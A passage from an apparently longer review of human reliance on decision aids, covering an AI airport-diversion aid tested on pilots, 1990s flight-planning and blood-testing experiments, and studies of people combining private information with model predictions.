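Unlike the plain table, the version with recommendations also had highlights, and these counted against Berlin. The aid marked the runway's braking action there, "medium to good", in red, although the pilots considered it harmless. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it, but many of those with an AI version found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot with continuous hints said that red "doesn't look so good" and that she had looked at Hanover for that reason, even though the braking action was fine.

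Half of the pilots with continuous hints chose Hanover, although the aid never recommended it to them. Some of the effect of the recommendations may therefore have come from the highlights that accompanied them. Researchers would have to test recommendations without highlights to separate the two effects. If the highlights did matter, an aid can draw attention away from a factor it overlooks by making a minor one conspicuous, even when the information it shows is accurate.

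Oddly, adding recommendations to the plain table raised the number of pilots who chose Hanover from one to six, but adding them to continuous hints lowered it from four to three. Zhang and colleagues would explain this by forward reasoning, since pilots who have followed the situation all along can use a recommendation to check their own ideas. But the Hamburg scenario is a poor test of that explanation, as they partly acknowledge. During normal flight, the pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly, which was little help in finding a good airport near Hamburg. It was also unclear from the think-aloud records whether recommendations influenced the pilots' reasoning differently in the two groups. The pattern may be due to chance, since the numbers are so small.

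Hanover was also the usual alternate and had the airline's approval. This cannot easily explain the difference between the groups, because pilots without AI could get the same answer from the airline, yet only one of them chose Hanover. It does make it less certain that each individual choice was "overreliance", since some of the six may have chosen Hanover out of habit or to follow the airline's wishes rather than because of the aid.

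The scenario ended when the pilot announced a decision, so it doesn't show how much harm choosing Hanover would do. A real crew would have to ask a controller for clearance to Hanover and might learn at that point that it was full. They could then choose again, having lost only a few minutes and a little fuel. If the airport filled up later, during the approach, the consequences could be more serious.

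Airliners also normally have two pilots. The researchers tested pilots alone because recruiting pairs would have made the sample much smaller, and because the industry has long been interested in single-pilot flights. A second pilot could well have thought of traffic. If each pilot had a 75 per cent chance of overlooking it, independently of the other, both would overlook it about 56 per cent of the time. Pilots in a real crew are unlikely to be independent, because they look at the same screen and influence each other. In interviews after the flights, one captain said he avoids naming his preferred airport first, because the first officer would then just agree. He thought an aid might likewise hold back its recommendation until the pilots had reached their own view.

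### How the pilots used the recommendations

Zhang and colleagues used the think-aloud records to identify three ways pilots arrived at a set of options and twelve strategies for choosing among them. In the Hamburg scenario, 31 of the 32 pilots considered self-generated options, meaning airports they came up with independently of the order in the table. Most did so by asking what the airline preferred or looking for airports they knew.

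All eight pilots who were given only recommendations also considered options of their own, which complicates the worry that a recommendation makes people stop thinking. Six of them still chose Hanover. The airline's preferences and the pilots' familiarity with the region could both have led them back to it. Considering more options does not by itself bring a new factor to mind. To notice one, a pilot has to ask what else the closure of Hamburg would change.

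Five of the eight also considered the recommended airports, and none of them raised traffic, while two of the three who ignored the recommendations did. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots needed forward reasoning to think beyond the aid's limits. The pattern fits their view, but chance alone would put both pilots who raised traffic among those three in about 11 per cent of cases. The pilots also chose whether to look at the recommendations, and those who tend to work things out alone may be more likely both to ignore the aid and to remember the traffic. In the combined version, at least six pilots considered the recommendations and five named traffic, so at least three must have done both, which shows that pilots can look at a recommendation and still notice what it omits.

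In the Hamburg scenario, three pilots used the recommendation only to confirm a choice they already had in mind. The researchers consider this use the most promising, and it may have saved time in the medical emergency. But it has a weakness when the aid leaves out a factor such as traffic. A pilot whose first thought is the usual alternate will see Hanover at the top of the list and feel more certain, even though neither the pilot nor the aid has considered traffic.

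Another three pilots, all in the Hamburg scenario, used what Zhang and colleagues call "recommendation as fallback". They examined their own options first, were satisfied with none of them, and then took an airport that the aid recommended. This reverses the usual idea of a human safeguard, in which the person's judgement takes over when the software has no more useful advice. Pilots who do this think independently, but they examine the options they reject more closely than the one they choose. It is not clear from the published counts whether any of the three chose Hanover.

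The researchers also describe a pattern they call negotiation, in which pilots edited the aid's criteria. The aid loaded a preset list for each type of emergency, and pilots could remove or relax a criterion and watch the recommendations change. Three pilots did this in the Hamburg scenario. Some pilots edited the list because they disagreed with a preset value, and others because they were surprised that their favourite airport was missing. If the favourite then appeared, they took it as confirmation, which seems unjustified because they had adjusted the criteria until the aid recommended it. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend his choice and so thought further about the decision, which was arguably a more useful outcome.

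Pilots could not have fixed the omission by editing, because the list had no criterion for traffic. A pilot who had thought of traffic could only ignore Hanover or change other criteria until it dropped down the list for reasons unrelated to traffic. One participant suggested an extra column that pilots could fill in themselves for cases outside the system's criteria. This would help a crew that had heard from a controller record and compare the capacity of several airports, but it would not prompt a crew to call a controller if they had not thought of it.

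### Where they went instead

Eighteen pilots avoided Hanover. All 11 who had seen no recommendations chose Berlin. Of the seven who had seen recommendations, three chose Berlin, two Düsseldorf, one Cologne and one Frankfurt. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this split, which comes from adding up their counts after the fact. Three of the 11 had avoided Hanover for reasons other than traffic. Without them, all eight pilots who had seen no recommendations chose Berlin, compared with three of the seven who had seen them.

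One possible explanation is that pilots who reject the top recommendation are still influenced by the rest of the list. Düsseldorf was the third recommendation, and Berlin was not recommended. The red highlights are a less likely cause, because the pilots with continuous hints also saw them, and the four of them who avoided Hanover all went to Berlin. But the pattern would disappear if a few pilots had chosen differently, and people can nearly always think of a reason for a pattern after seeing it in the data.

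There is also no evidence that Berlin was the better replacement. The focus group considered it valid, but the airline was equally happy with Düsseldorf. The researchers did not specify how many other diverted flights were heading for either airport. In a real closure, that number could determine which airport was the better choice, as it did in the worked example with acceptance probabilities.

### Did the recommendations save time?

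After the engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds faster with AI recommendations than with the plain table, 99 seconds faster with continuous hints and 119 seconds faster with both. Only the last two differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Pilots with the plain table were about as fast as those with either form of support by itself, because most pilots checked only the nearest airport or two.

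In the Hamburg scenario, decision times did not differ reliably between the versions. The pilots had plenty of time and used it to compare airports in depth, whatever the tablet showed, so hurry cannot explain why six of the eight pilots with recommendations overlooked traffic. The recommendations left out traffic without saving the pilots time in return.

*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) attributes faster decisions to the combination alone. That fits the medical emergency better than the engine failure, in which continuous hints alone also led to faster decisions than the plain table. The researchers started the clock when the pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so they did not count the minutes pilots had already spent studying the hints. Moving work into a quiet part of the flight is an advantage, but it takes up attention that the measurements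 leave out.

### The pilots' own question

In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the aid's greatest benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several sources. This benefit did not depend on AI, since the plain table provided it too. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. One pilot who had the combined version described the temptation to accept an instant answer: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

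Few pilots asked how the AI worked. Three wanted to know why it gave a certain recommendation and four wanted to know how it weighted the criteria, but 17 wanted to know exactly what it took into account. They asked whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel figure included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Pilots could get all these answers from a precise label on each column, but not from an explanation of the algorithm.

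This looks like the right instinct for catching a factor the aid leaves out, but the examples all concern figures already on the screen. Pilots who see a fuel column have a reason to ask what it includes, but there was no column that would lead them to ask about traffic. The general notice at the start left them to think of that question themselves, and because every participant heard the notice, the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

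The continuous hints and the editable criteria come from earlier interviews. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed pilots two simple prototypes, one that ranked airports and one that only pointed out facts worth knowing. The pilots did not intend to trust either blindly, yet they rejected features meant to adjust their trust at the moment of decision. The researchers concluded that designers should help pilots fit a tool to their own purposes, which they call appropriation.

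In the earlier ranking prototype, pilots had to specify their criteria before they saw any suggested airports. The 2024 version loaded the criteria automatically and made editing optional. Several participants in the simulator study proposed going back to having pilots specify criteria first, apparently unprompted. A pilot who has to write down what matters before seeing Hanover ranked first might be more likely to think of traffic. Nobody seems to have tested this with an aid that lacks a factor. The early prototype also suggested suitable criteria to save time, which could steer pilots back towards the factors the designers had thought of.

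### Support for the process

Zhang and colleagues used these results to develop a broader proposal called process-oriented support. Designers would first find out which part of a decision people struggle with and then help with that part, instead of computing an answer for them. For the pilots, the hard part was gathering information. The aid can still give recommendations, but towards the end, when the person already has a view that the recommendation can confirm or challenge. Continuous support is one way to put the idea into practice.

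In medical emergencies, designers may need to do little to ensure that people form a judgment before they see a recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on AI support during such emergencies in which participants had often made an initial decision before a recommendation arrived, and then used the recommendation as a check. A system for reading X-rays can prepare its advice before the doctor opens the image, but in an emergency the software receives most of the facts at the same time as the medical team, or later. The Hamburg pilots who received recommendations had no time to decide first, because the ranked list appeared as soon as they selected the type of emergency.

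Continuous hints cannot reveal a missing factor, because they use the same data as the recommendations. At most, they can avoid disturbing the pilot's own thinking. The pilots with the plain table were disturbed least and did best in the Hamburg scenario, but they were also the slowest after the engine failure. Removing the AI to protect people from its omissions also removes its help in the situations it handles well.

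### Later studies of diversion aids

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Hamburg test. Most related work comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which has been developing its own aids for diversions. This work mainly concerns usability, workload and trust.

The study by González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, comes closest to testing whether a second pilot would have thought of traffic, because it used two-pilot crews. Seven crews in a full-motion simulator had to deal with wing flaps that would not retract fully while the weather was bad at several airports. Their aid ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, stopping margin and crosswind, with weights that the pilots could change. The crews used the ranking within their usual decision procedure, liked being able to understand it, and reported a very low workload. But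 every crew had the aid, and no outside event disrupted the ranking, so the study cannot settle whether a second pilot would have helped in this way.

*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, reports a more pointed response to a related prototype, which was demonstrated to 14 pilots by video call. Thirteen said its filter for airline airports did not adequately cover operational needs. They wanted to add the availability of maintenance, medical care and ground handling, and of a second independent runway in case one closed at short notice. Experienced pilots can evidently name missing factors when asked to review a tool at leisure. The list does not include diverted traffic, perhaps because both scenarios involved a technical fault on a single aircraft. Reviewers are likely to notice the omissions that the test cases bring to mind.

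Ternus (2026), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, compared two versions of DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System that differed in transparency. The more transparent version did not necessarily increase trust, but it helped pilots judge whether their level of trust was appropriate. But a pilot can trust an aid sensibly in general and still miss the one factor that matters on a particular flight.

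DLR's newer designs are more flexible about the factors they include. DLR says its assistant Hawkeye processes weather, infrastructure and operational conditions and adjusts their weights to the situation. Better weights would help if the aid gave too much importance to a slightly wet runway, but not if it had no data on traffic.

Training a decision aid on pilots' choices does not necessarily correct the omission either. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, trained models for the advisory system on a survey in which pilots ranked alternate airports. They expanded its 12 scenarios into 7,140 artificial ones, and the best model matched the assigned choice in about 86 per cent of cases. The survey described each airport by seven factors, including fuel, wind and the number of runways, but not traffic or free capacity. The pilots' answers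 therefore could not reflect what they knew about diverted flights, and the models could not learn it.

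## Flight planning and blood testing with brittle aids

Thirty years before the Hamburg experiment, Layton and colleagues tested their route-planning aid, which overlooked the uncertainty of weather forecasts. They recorded 30 airline pilots thinking aloud as they rerouted flights around storms. The recordings show how a person can examine several options and still choose the computer's bad one.

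The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each spent about half of a three-hour session learning one of three versions of the software, with ten pilots per version. All three versions had the same maps of current and forecast weather and display of fuel and arrival times for up to four routes, but they differed in who proposed a route.

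| Version | What the pilot did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | Drew a route by clicking on navigation points | Calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes |
| Constraints | Set limits on turbulence and precipitation, or drew a route | Found the shortest route within the limits |
| Automatic | Received a route at the start, and could then set limits or draw another | Found the shortest route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation |

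All the pilots worked through four cases in the same order. Like those in the Hamburg scenario, they received acceptable recommendations from the computer in the first two cases before seeing the poor one.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that they left out factors a full description of the problem would need. These include the uncertainty of forecasts, airport congestion, passengers' connections and the paths of other aircraft.

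### A route between two storms

In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had just taken off. Thunderstorms were scattered across its path, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could not climb above 33,000. The automatic version proposed a route to the east that ran between two severe storms. The software treated the forecast as fact, and the forecast showed the gap staying open. But summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. Layton and colleagues considered a route to the west clearly better, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end.

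The software could also find a western route if the pilot accepted light turbulence and light precipitation, but it chose the eastern route if the pilot accepted neither. The stricter setting applied only to hazards in the forecast, and it led to the riskier choice.

One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the computer's eastern route, as did three of the ten with the constraints version and four of the ten with the automatic version. Smith and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, which is correct but compares four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues report no statistical test of these counts. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p value of 0.30 for the automatic version against sketching, and 0.45 for all three versions together. A 95 per cent interval for the difference between automatic and sketching runs from 8 percentage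 points fewer bad choices with the automatic version to 60 points more. A study would need between 30 and 40 pilots per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 40 per cent.

The counts from Case 3 alone therefore do not establish that automatic recommendations mislead pilots, though they are in the same direction as the Hamburg result. An exact test combining the two comparisons of recommendations with no recommendations gives a two-sided p value of about 0.01. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the groups to combine were chosen after the results were known.

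### Returning to the recommendation by default

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out specific routes of more than one kind, such as one to the east and one to the west. Only five of the sketching pilots and three of those with constraints did so (p < 0.022). The difference may be partly due to counting, because if the route already on the screen counted as one kind, a pilot with the automatic version needed to add only one more. Even so, most of these pilots considered a real alternative to the route on the screen, and four of the ten then chose the eastern route.

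Layton and colleagues found the same sequence in several pilots. The pilot noted the computer's eastern route and then produced a western one, either by drawing it or by changing the limits. He rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. No other plausible route occurred to him, so he took the eastern one.

The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of strategy elimination by aspects. A person using it discards any option that fails one criterion, without weighing the failure against the option's other merits. Someone looking for a flat might rule out every flat without a balcony and end up renting a damp one that has a balcony. In Case 3, the failure may not have been serious. A pilot with the constraints version found moderate turbulence on his western route, raised the altitude of one leg to avoid it, and eventually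 chose a western route.

The comparison was also uneven. The computer had selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence or precipitation along it, so a pilot who checked the same forecast for turbulence would find none. The route's weakness was that the gap might close, and no display showed that. Pilots could reject the western route using a fact on the screen but needed their own knowledge of storms to reject the eastern one.

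At least some of them had that knowledge. One pilot who followed this sequence said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen. The researchers' questions may have hinted at the answer, but his remark suggests that he could have judged the routes correctly but did not do so while planning.

This was overreliance, but Layton and colleagues object to using the word as an explanation. They call such labels "shallow" because the labels do not explain how the design affected the pilot's thinking. The word also implies blind acceptance, which does not describe pilots who drew up alternatives.

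The distinction affects what a designer should do. A designer who thinks the pilots trusted the computer too much might add a reminder to consider other routes, but nine of the ten had already done so. If pilots instead discard a route for one fault, it would make more sense to show both routes side by side and compare them on every criterion, including how close each comes to a storm that might grow.

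Still, this explanation doesn't rule out trust in the computer. After rejecting the western route, a pilot could have looked for another western path or asked what was wrong with the eastern one. Layton and colleagues do not fully explain why the computer's route became the default at that point. Pilots may have turned to it because it was there first, because it came from a computer, or because no other complete route was left on the screen.

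### Drawing past the edge of a storm

Case 1 gives clearer evidence that the design changed how pilots thought. A line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois, and all 30 pilots went north of it. The computer's route passed fairly close to the storm. Nine of the ten pilots with constraints and nine of the ten with the automatic version chose that route, compared with two of the ten who sketched. Six of the sketching pilots stayed further north (p < 0.004 for the differences between versions).

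Layton and colleagues trace this to the mechanics of drawing:

1. A sketching pilot had to build the route one leg at a time.
2. North of the storm, he reached a navigation point where he could either turn south towards the destination or continue along the northern side. To choose the next leg, he zoomed in.
3. The enlarged map showed how closely the southward turn passed the forecast storm. Because he was deciding on that very leg, he asked himself what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted.

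One sketching pilot said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." The pilots who received a complete route mostly viewed it on the national map, where it seemed to clear the storm, and did not examine it more closely. Only five of the ten pilots with the automatic version displayed the airway network, which they would have needed to compare individual legs. All ten sketching pilots displayed it, as did nine of those with constraints (p < 0.013).

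This account fits both the pilots' remarks and the maps they opened. It is still an interpretation, because drawing a route also differs from receiving one in other ways, such as the time it takes. Researchers could test it by giving pilots a finished route and then making them look at the part nearest the storm.

The researchers had not foreseen the result. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast uncertainty, but did not notice that the prediction applied to Case 1. They acknowledge that, much like the pilots who used the automatic version, they had not thought enough about the uncertain weather in that case.

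Layton and colleagues regard the computer's route and the more northerly ones in Case 1 as equally reasonable, so no pilot chose badly. The case still shows, with good statistical support, that a ready-made route can keep pilots from considering a factor the computer overlooked. In Case 3 the same neglect could do harm, but too few pilots took part to measure how much more often it did.

### What sketching cost

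One sketching pilot ended up with the bad eastern route without any recommendation. He too worked leg by leg. From Pueblo, he picked Amarillo over Tucumcari because it was further from a storm, and he chose the next point in the same way. Each step looked sensible, but together they took him between the two severe storms, and he never compared the whole route with a western one. In the debriefing, he also said the western route was clearly better. Drawing one leg at a time had made pilots notice the storm's edge in Case 1, but here it kept a pilot from considering the route as a whole.

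He also used the wrong map to plan the start of the flight. The forecast map showed storms south of Pueblo, which probably contributed to his decision to turn east, but the current weather map showed none there. Layton and colleagues found that other pilots made the same mistake and seemed unaware of which map they had open.

Sketching had drawbacks even when it kept pilots out of danger. Two pilots each made six attempts in Case 3 before settling on a route. Another chose a route all the way round the eastern side of the storms, which needed 24 per cent more fuel than the western route.

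In Case 2, a storm lay across the route from Oakland to Joliet, with tailwinds north of it and headwinds south of it. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map. Nine of the pilots with the constraints version and all ten with the automatic version went north (p < 0.044). The software took wind into account, which protected pilots from overlooking it.

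In Case 4, pilots chose between a slightly shorter route north of a storm and a southern route further from the storm's likely path. The northern route saved about 2 per cent of the fuel and three minutes. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, with no clear difference between versions. Layton and colleagues attributed these choices to differences in how pilots weighed the risk, and treated neither choice as wrong. A pilot who departs from the computer's route may therefore just have different priorities.

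Because both sketching and recommendations had drawbacks, Layton and colleagues reject the rule that designers should avoid automation to keep people involved. They suggest that the computer find the best route north of the storm and the best route south of it, then let the pilot compare them. It could also warn when a route runs close to a developing storm, or refuse to suggest such a route. A dispatcher and a crew could check each other's plans as well.

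They did not test any of these ideas and saw a weakness in some of them. Pilots might consider only the routes the computer offers and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all the offered routes are poor.

### Dispatchers and early recommendations

The 1997 paper by Smith et al. covers 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers (the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground), who used three designs of a flight-planning tool. The earlier study also had 30 pilots, so the dispatchers are probably what this paper added.

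According to the paper, an early recommendation can affect both how people assess the situation and how they judge the alternatives. The effect on assessment may be more serious when the aid overlooks a factor. A planner can redo a poor comparison of routes, but one who never thought of the storm as uncertain has no reason to reconsider.

It is less certain how much of this is due to timing. In 1994, pilots made almost the same choices whether the route appeared automatically or they requested it. In Case 3, four pilots with the automatic version and three with constraints chose the bad route, and in Case 1, nine of ten in each group took the computer's route. This may be because both groups received recommendations early. Pilots with constraints could request a route almost immediately, and one did so in Case 3 after only a brief look at the weather. An experiment on timing would have to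 withhold the computer's answer from some people until they had worked out their own.

### An aid that criticises the user's answer

Some decision aids, called critiquing systems or critics, already wait for the user to propose a solution and then look for problems with it. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes how such a system checks the proposal against the known circumstances, points out risks and suggests improvements or alternatives. DRDC, Canada's defence research agency, recommends critics for open-ended work in which designers cannot practically supply complete knowledge. A critic can be useful without having the right answer, much as a spelling checker can find errors in a letter without any information about what the letter should say.

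Philip Smith, who worked on the flight studies, and a team led by Stephanie Guerlain tried this approach in blood testing. Before a transfusion, a laboratory may have to find out which antibodies a patient has against other people's red blood cells, because a mismatch can cause a dangerous reaction. Medical technologists mix the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells. They know which antigens (the markers that antibodies attach to) each sample carries. The following results are invented and much simpler than a real test.

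| Sample | Antigens on the red cells | Reaction with the patient's plasma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | Yes |
| 2 | X | Yes |
| 3 | Z | No |

The second sample indicates an antibody against X. The first sample would react because of that antibody whether or not the patient also has one against Y, so the X antibody can mask a Y antibody. To check for the Y antibody, the technologist needs a sample with Y but without X. If she concludes "X only" without this test, a critiquing program can flag that she has not ruled out Y. The program can do this without making its own diagnosis, as long as it has a rule for what counts as ruling out an antibody.

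The third sample seems to exclude an antibody against Z, but a weak antibody may not produce a visible reaction. A program that treated every missing reaction as proof would make the same kind of mistake as the flight planner that treated the forecast as certain. *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system* (Smith, Obradovich and colleagues, 1998) lists masking and noisy data among the task's typical difficulties. Technologists also make reasoning errors, and *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain and colleagues, 1996) explores several expert system designs intended to reduce them.

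### How technologists did with a critic

The main experiment in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared two groups of medical technologists on four cases. One group had a critiquing system, which gave feedback in the context of their work, and the other had no decision support. The group with the critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases overall (p < 0.000005). Guerlain's team later covered the subject in a longer journal article, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999).

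Chance is a very poor explanation for a difference with that p value, but the p value does not measure the size of the improvement. It also covers all four cases together, including one where the computer's knowledge fell short. In that case, Guerlain and colleagues found fewer errors with the critic, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The evidence that a critic helps is therefore strong for a set of mostly suitable cases but weak for cases where its knowledge falls short.

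Even a result of no harm would be encouraging, because a poor recommendation can leave people worse off than having no aid. Guerlain and colleagues contrast their result with partly automated systems, whose users often fail to recover from the computer's faulty reasoning. They explain that technologists who have already worked through a case themselves have a basis for judging the computer's objections. The computer can also check the technologists' reasoning for slips, so each may catch the other's errors.

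The experiment does not test that explanation directly, because the comparison group had no aid. Researchers could test whether critiquing is safer by adding a group whose aid makes recommendations and has the same gaps in its knowledge. The blood-testing and flight-planning results are also hard to compare with confidence. The tasks differ, and a critiquing system with incomplete knowledge of a case may still give partly useful feedback, whereas the eastern route in Case 3 was bad as a whole.

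### What each arrangement asks of the user

A critic cannot account for a factor that its designers left out. If the flight-planning software in Case 3 had been a critic using the same forecast, it would have flagged no problems with the eastern route, and a pilot who had drawn that route might have taken the lack of objections as approval. A pilot who had drawn the western route would have received an objection about turbulence, and would have needed to keep a good route despite criticism that was accurate but incomplete.

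| | Aid that recommends | Aid that critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice appears | The user may have done no work on the problem | The user has drafted an answer |
| If the user overlooks the missing factor | The user may accept a bad recommendation | The user may take silence as approval |
| If the user knows about the missing factor | The user must reject the recommendation and find another option | The user must hold on to a good answer despite objections |
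| Time and skill | The user can save time when the advice is good | The user does the whole task every time |

A critic may help because the user can think of the missing factor before the software directs attention elsewhere. Users lose that benefit if they accept its objections too easily. In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots who sketched routes avoided the eastern route, compared with six of the ten who received it automatically. Suppose that a critic had objected to all nine routes, and that any pilot who accepted the objection would have switched to the eastern route. At least seven of the nine would have had to keep their routes for the critic's group to do better than the automatic group. The counts are too small to treat this example as a prediction, but it shows that a critic's value depends on how people respond to mistaken objections as well as on how well they work alone.

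When an aid recommends an option, users need the discipline to come up with a serious alternative and examine both equally hard. The pilots in Case 3 came up with an alternative more often than they examined both options equally hard. Users have to do this even though an acceptable-looking answer is already on the screen and the extra work will change nothing on most days.

Critiquing demands more work at the start. Users must be competent enough to draft an answer, have time to do it, and enter enough of their reasoning for the software to review. Qualified technologists doing a blood test can probably meet those conditions, but a pilot with a failed engine may not have the time, and a novice may have no draft worth criticising. Critiquing also gives up much of the help the computer gave in Case 2, unless the software suggests alternatives as well as raising objections. If a pilot had drawn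 a southern route, for example, it would have to point out that a northern one would save fuel. That is also a recommendation, but the pilot receives it after studying the storm.

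## Laboratory tasks in which the person knows more than the model

In the flight studies, pilots had to notice a gap in the software before they could do anything about it. In other experiments, researchers remove that step by showing participants a fact withheld from the model. They then measure how well participants combine that fact with the model's advice.

### A photograph that only the person sees

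In an online experiment, participants estimated the prices of 15 detached houses with help from a model. The researchers had trained the model on each house's street, city, floor area and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but gave it no photographs. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, then saw the model's prediction and adjusted it to reach a final answer. A random half of them also saw a photograph of every house. After excluding people with implausible or outlying answers, the researchers analysed 101 participants, 48 of whom had photographs.

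| Average error | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own estimate | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Final answer after seeing the prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

The photograph improved people's own estimates by 0.92 standard deviations and their final answers by 0.59. Participants beat the model by about $15,000, or 9 per cent, with the photograph (p < 0.001), but by only about $3,000 without it, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

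People beat the model less often than one might expect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Knowing a useful fact that the model lacks may be one thing that helps people improve on it, although one experiment with 15 houses can't establish that in general.

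The photograph cut the error of people's own estimates by about $51,000, but the error of their final answers by only $12,000. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because the model's prediction had already corrected many of the guesses that a photograph would have improved. But participants also missed much of the possible gain. If those with photographs had always chosen their own estimate or the model's, whichever was closer to the price, their error would have been $61,970 smaller than the model's. That figure is an upper limit, because nobody could choose correctly every time without knowing the price. Participants with photographs captured 45 per cent of that gain, but then lost nearly $13,000, on balance, through adjustments that left their answers further off than the model's number.

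Participants without photographs captured only 34 per cent of a smaller possible gain. The rise to 45 per cent with photographs could mean that people recognised the houses for which the picture mattered, or that they trusted themselves a little more on every house.

### Averaging with the model

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people do something like the latter. Its hypothesis is that they take a weighted average of the model's estimate and their own, and keep the weight roughly constant whether or not they have a valuable fact of their own. The paper calls this naive advice weighting:

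final answer = *w* × model's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

Suppose a baker has software that forecasts 100 customers for every Tuesday. On ordinary Tuesdays the forecast is exactly right, while her own estimate is 20 too low. One Tuesday there is a street market next door. The software has no data on markets, but the baker correctly expects this one to bring 60 extra customers. She always gives the software's forecast a weight of 0.6.

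| | Ordinary Tuesday | Market Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Baker's own estimate | 80 | 140 |
| Weighted average | 92 | 116 |
| Forecast plus the effect of the market | 100 | 160 |
| Customers who come | 100 | 160 |

She follows the software too loosely on the ordinary Tuesday, so her own error makes her answer 8 too low, and too closely on the market Tuesday, when her answer is 44 too low.

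The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let *M* be the forecast, *B* the baker's estimate for an ordinary day and *z* the effect of the market. On the market day her own estimate is *B* + *z*, so her answer is

*wM* + (1 − *w*)(*B* + *z*) = [*wM* + (1 − *w*)*B*] + (1 − *w*)*z*.

The answer includes only a fraction 1 − *w* of the private fact's effect, here 24 of the 60 extra customers. A lower *w* would include more of it but would also add more of her own error on ordinary Tuesdays, so no single weight is right for both kinds of day.

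She avoids this problem by adjusting the forecast for the market alone, giving *M* + *z*. The example favors this method because the forecast is perfect on ordinary days. If the software and the baker both made errors, and their errors were unrelated, averaging *M* and *B* could be more accurate than using either one. She should then average the two estimates for an ordinary day and add all of *z* afterwards.

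Adjusting also depends on a sensible estimate of *z*. If the baker expects 120 extra customers, she prepares for 220, which is 60 too many and as far off as if she had ignored the market. The weighted average would give 140, only 20 too low. With these numbers, averaging is more accurate whenever she expects more than about 91 extra customers. A fixed weight therefore limits the error when people exaggerate what they know, as Meehl worried they would if they saw broken legs everywhere.

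In the paper's first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They showed the expected bias, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers revealed which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked. This helped people judge when to depart from it and reduced their error by 25 per cent. In a third, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference between them does not measure the added benefit of this encouragement.

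These results transfer only loosely to a choice between airports, because a crew has to pick one airport and can't settle on a point between two. But a crew could make a similar mistake by lowering an airport's score too little. If the top airport scores 0.88 and the next scores 0.74, a crew that hears the first is full and mentally lowers its score to only 0.80 will still go there.

### Telling people what the model lacks

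Feature transparency did well in the demand task, but a larger experiment on a similar idea found no clear gain in accuracy. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of 24 houses. Everyone saw eight features of each house and a model's prediction. The researchers had removed three features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the material and finish. Participants saw the true price after each of the first 12 houses. The main results come from the other 12, for which they received no feedback.

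One group was told nothing about the missing features. A second group saw a notice at the start that named them. A third group saw the same notice and, with every house, a reminder that highlighted the three features in yellow and suggested taking them into account.

| Notice about the missing features | How much closer than the model participants came, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
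| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither notice made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall. Participants had largely worked out the three useful features for themselves. Across the groups, 80 per cent mentioned at least one of them when describing their method, and even people without a notice learned to use the finish rating and the bathrooms. Participants had a good chance to learn this because they had only eight features to scan and got 12 rounds of feedback. Holstein and colleagues expect notices to help more where people have hundreds of features to look through, or never learn how their predictions turned out.

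The results may also differ from those of the demand task because of how often the private information mattered. Naive advice weighting does the most harm when a fact is decisive in some cases and worthless in others, because the right weight then changes from case to case. The house features could be used in every case.

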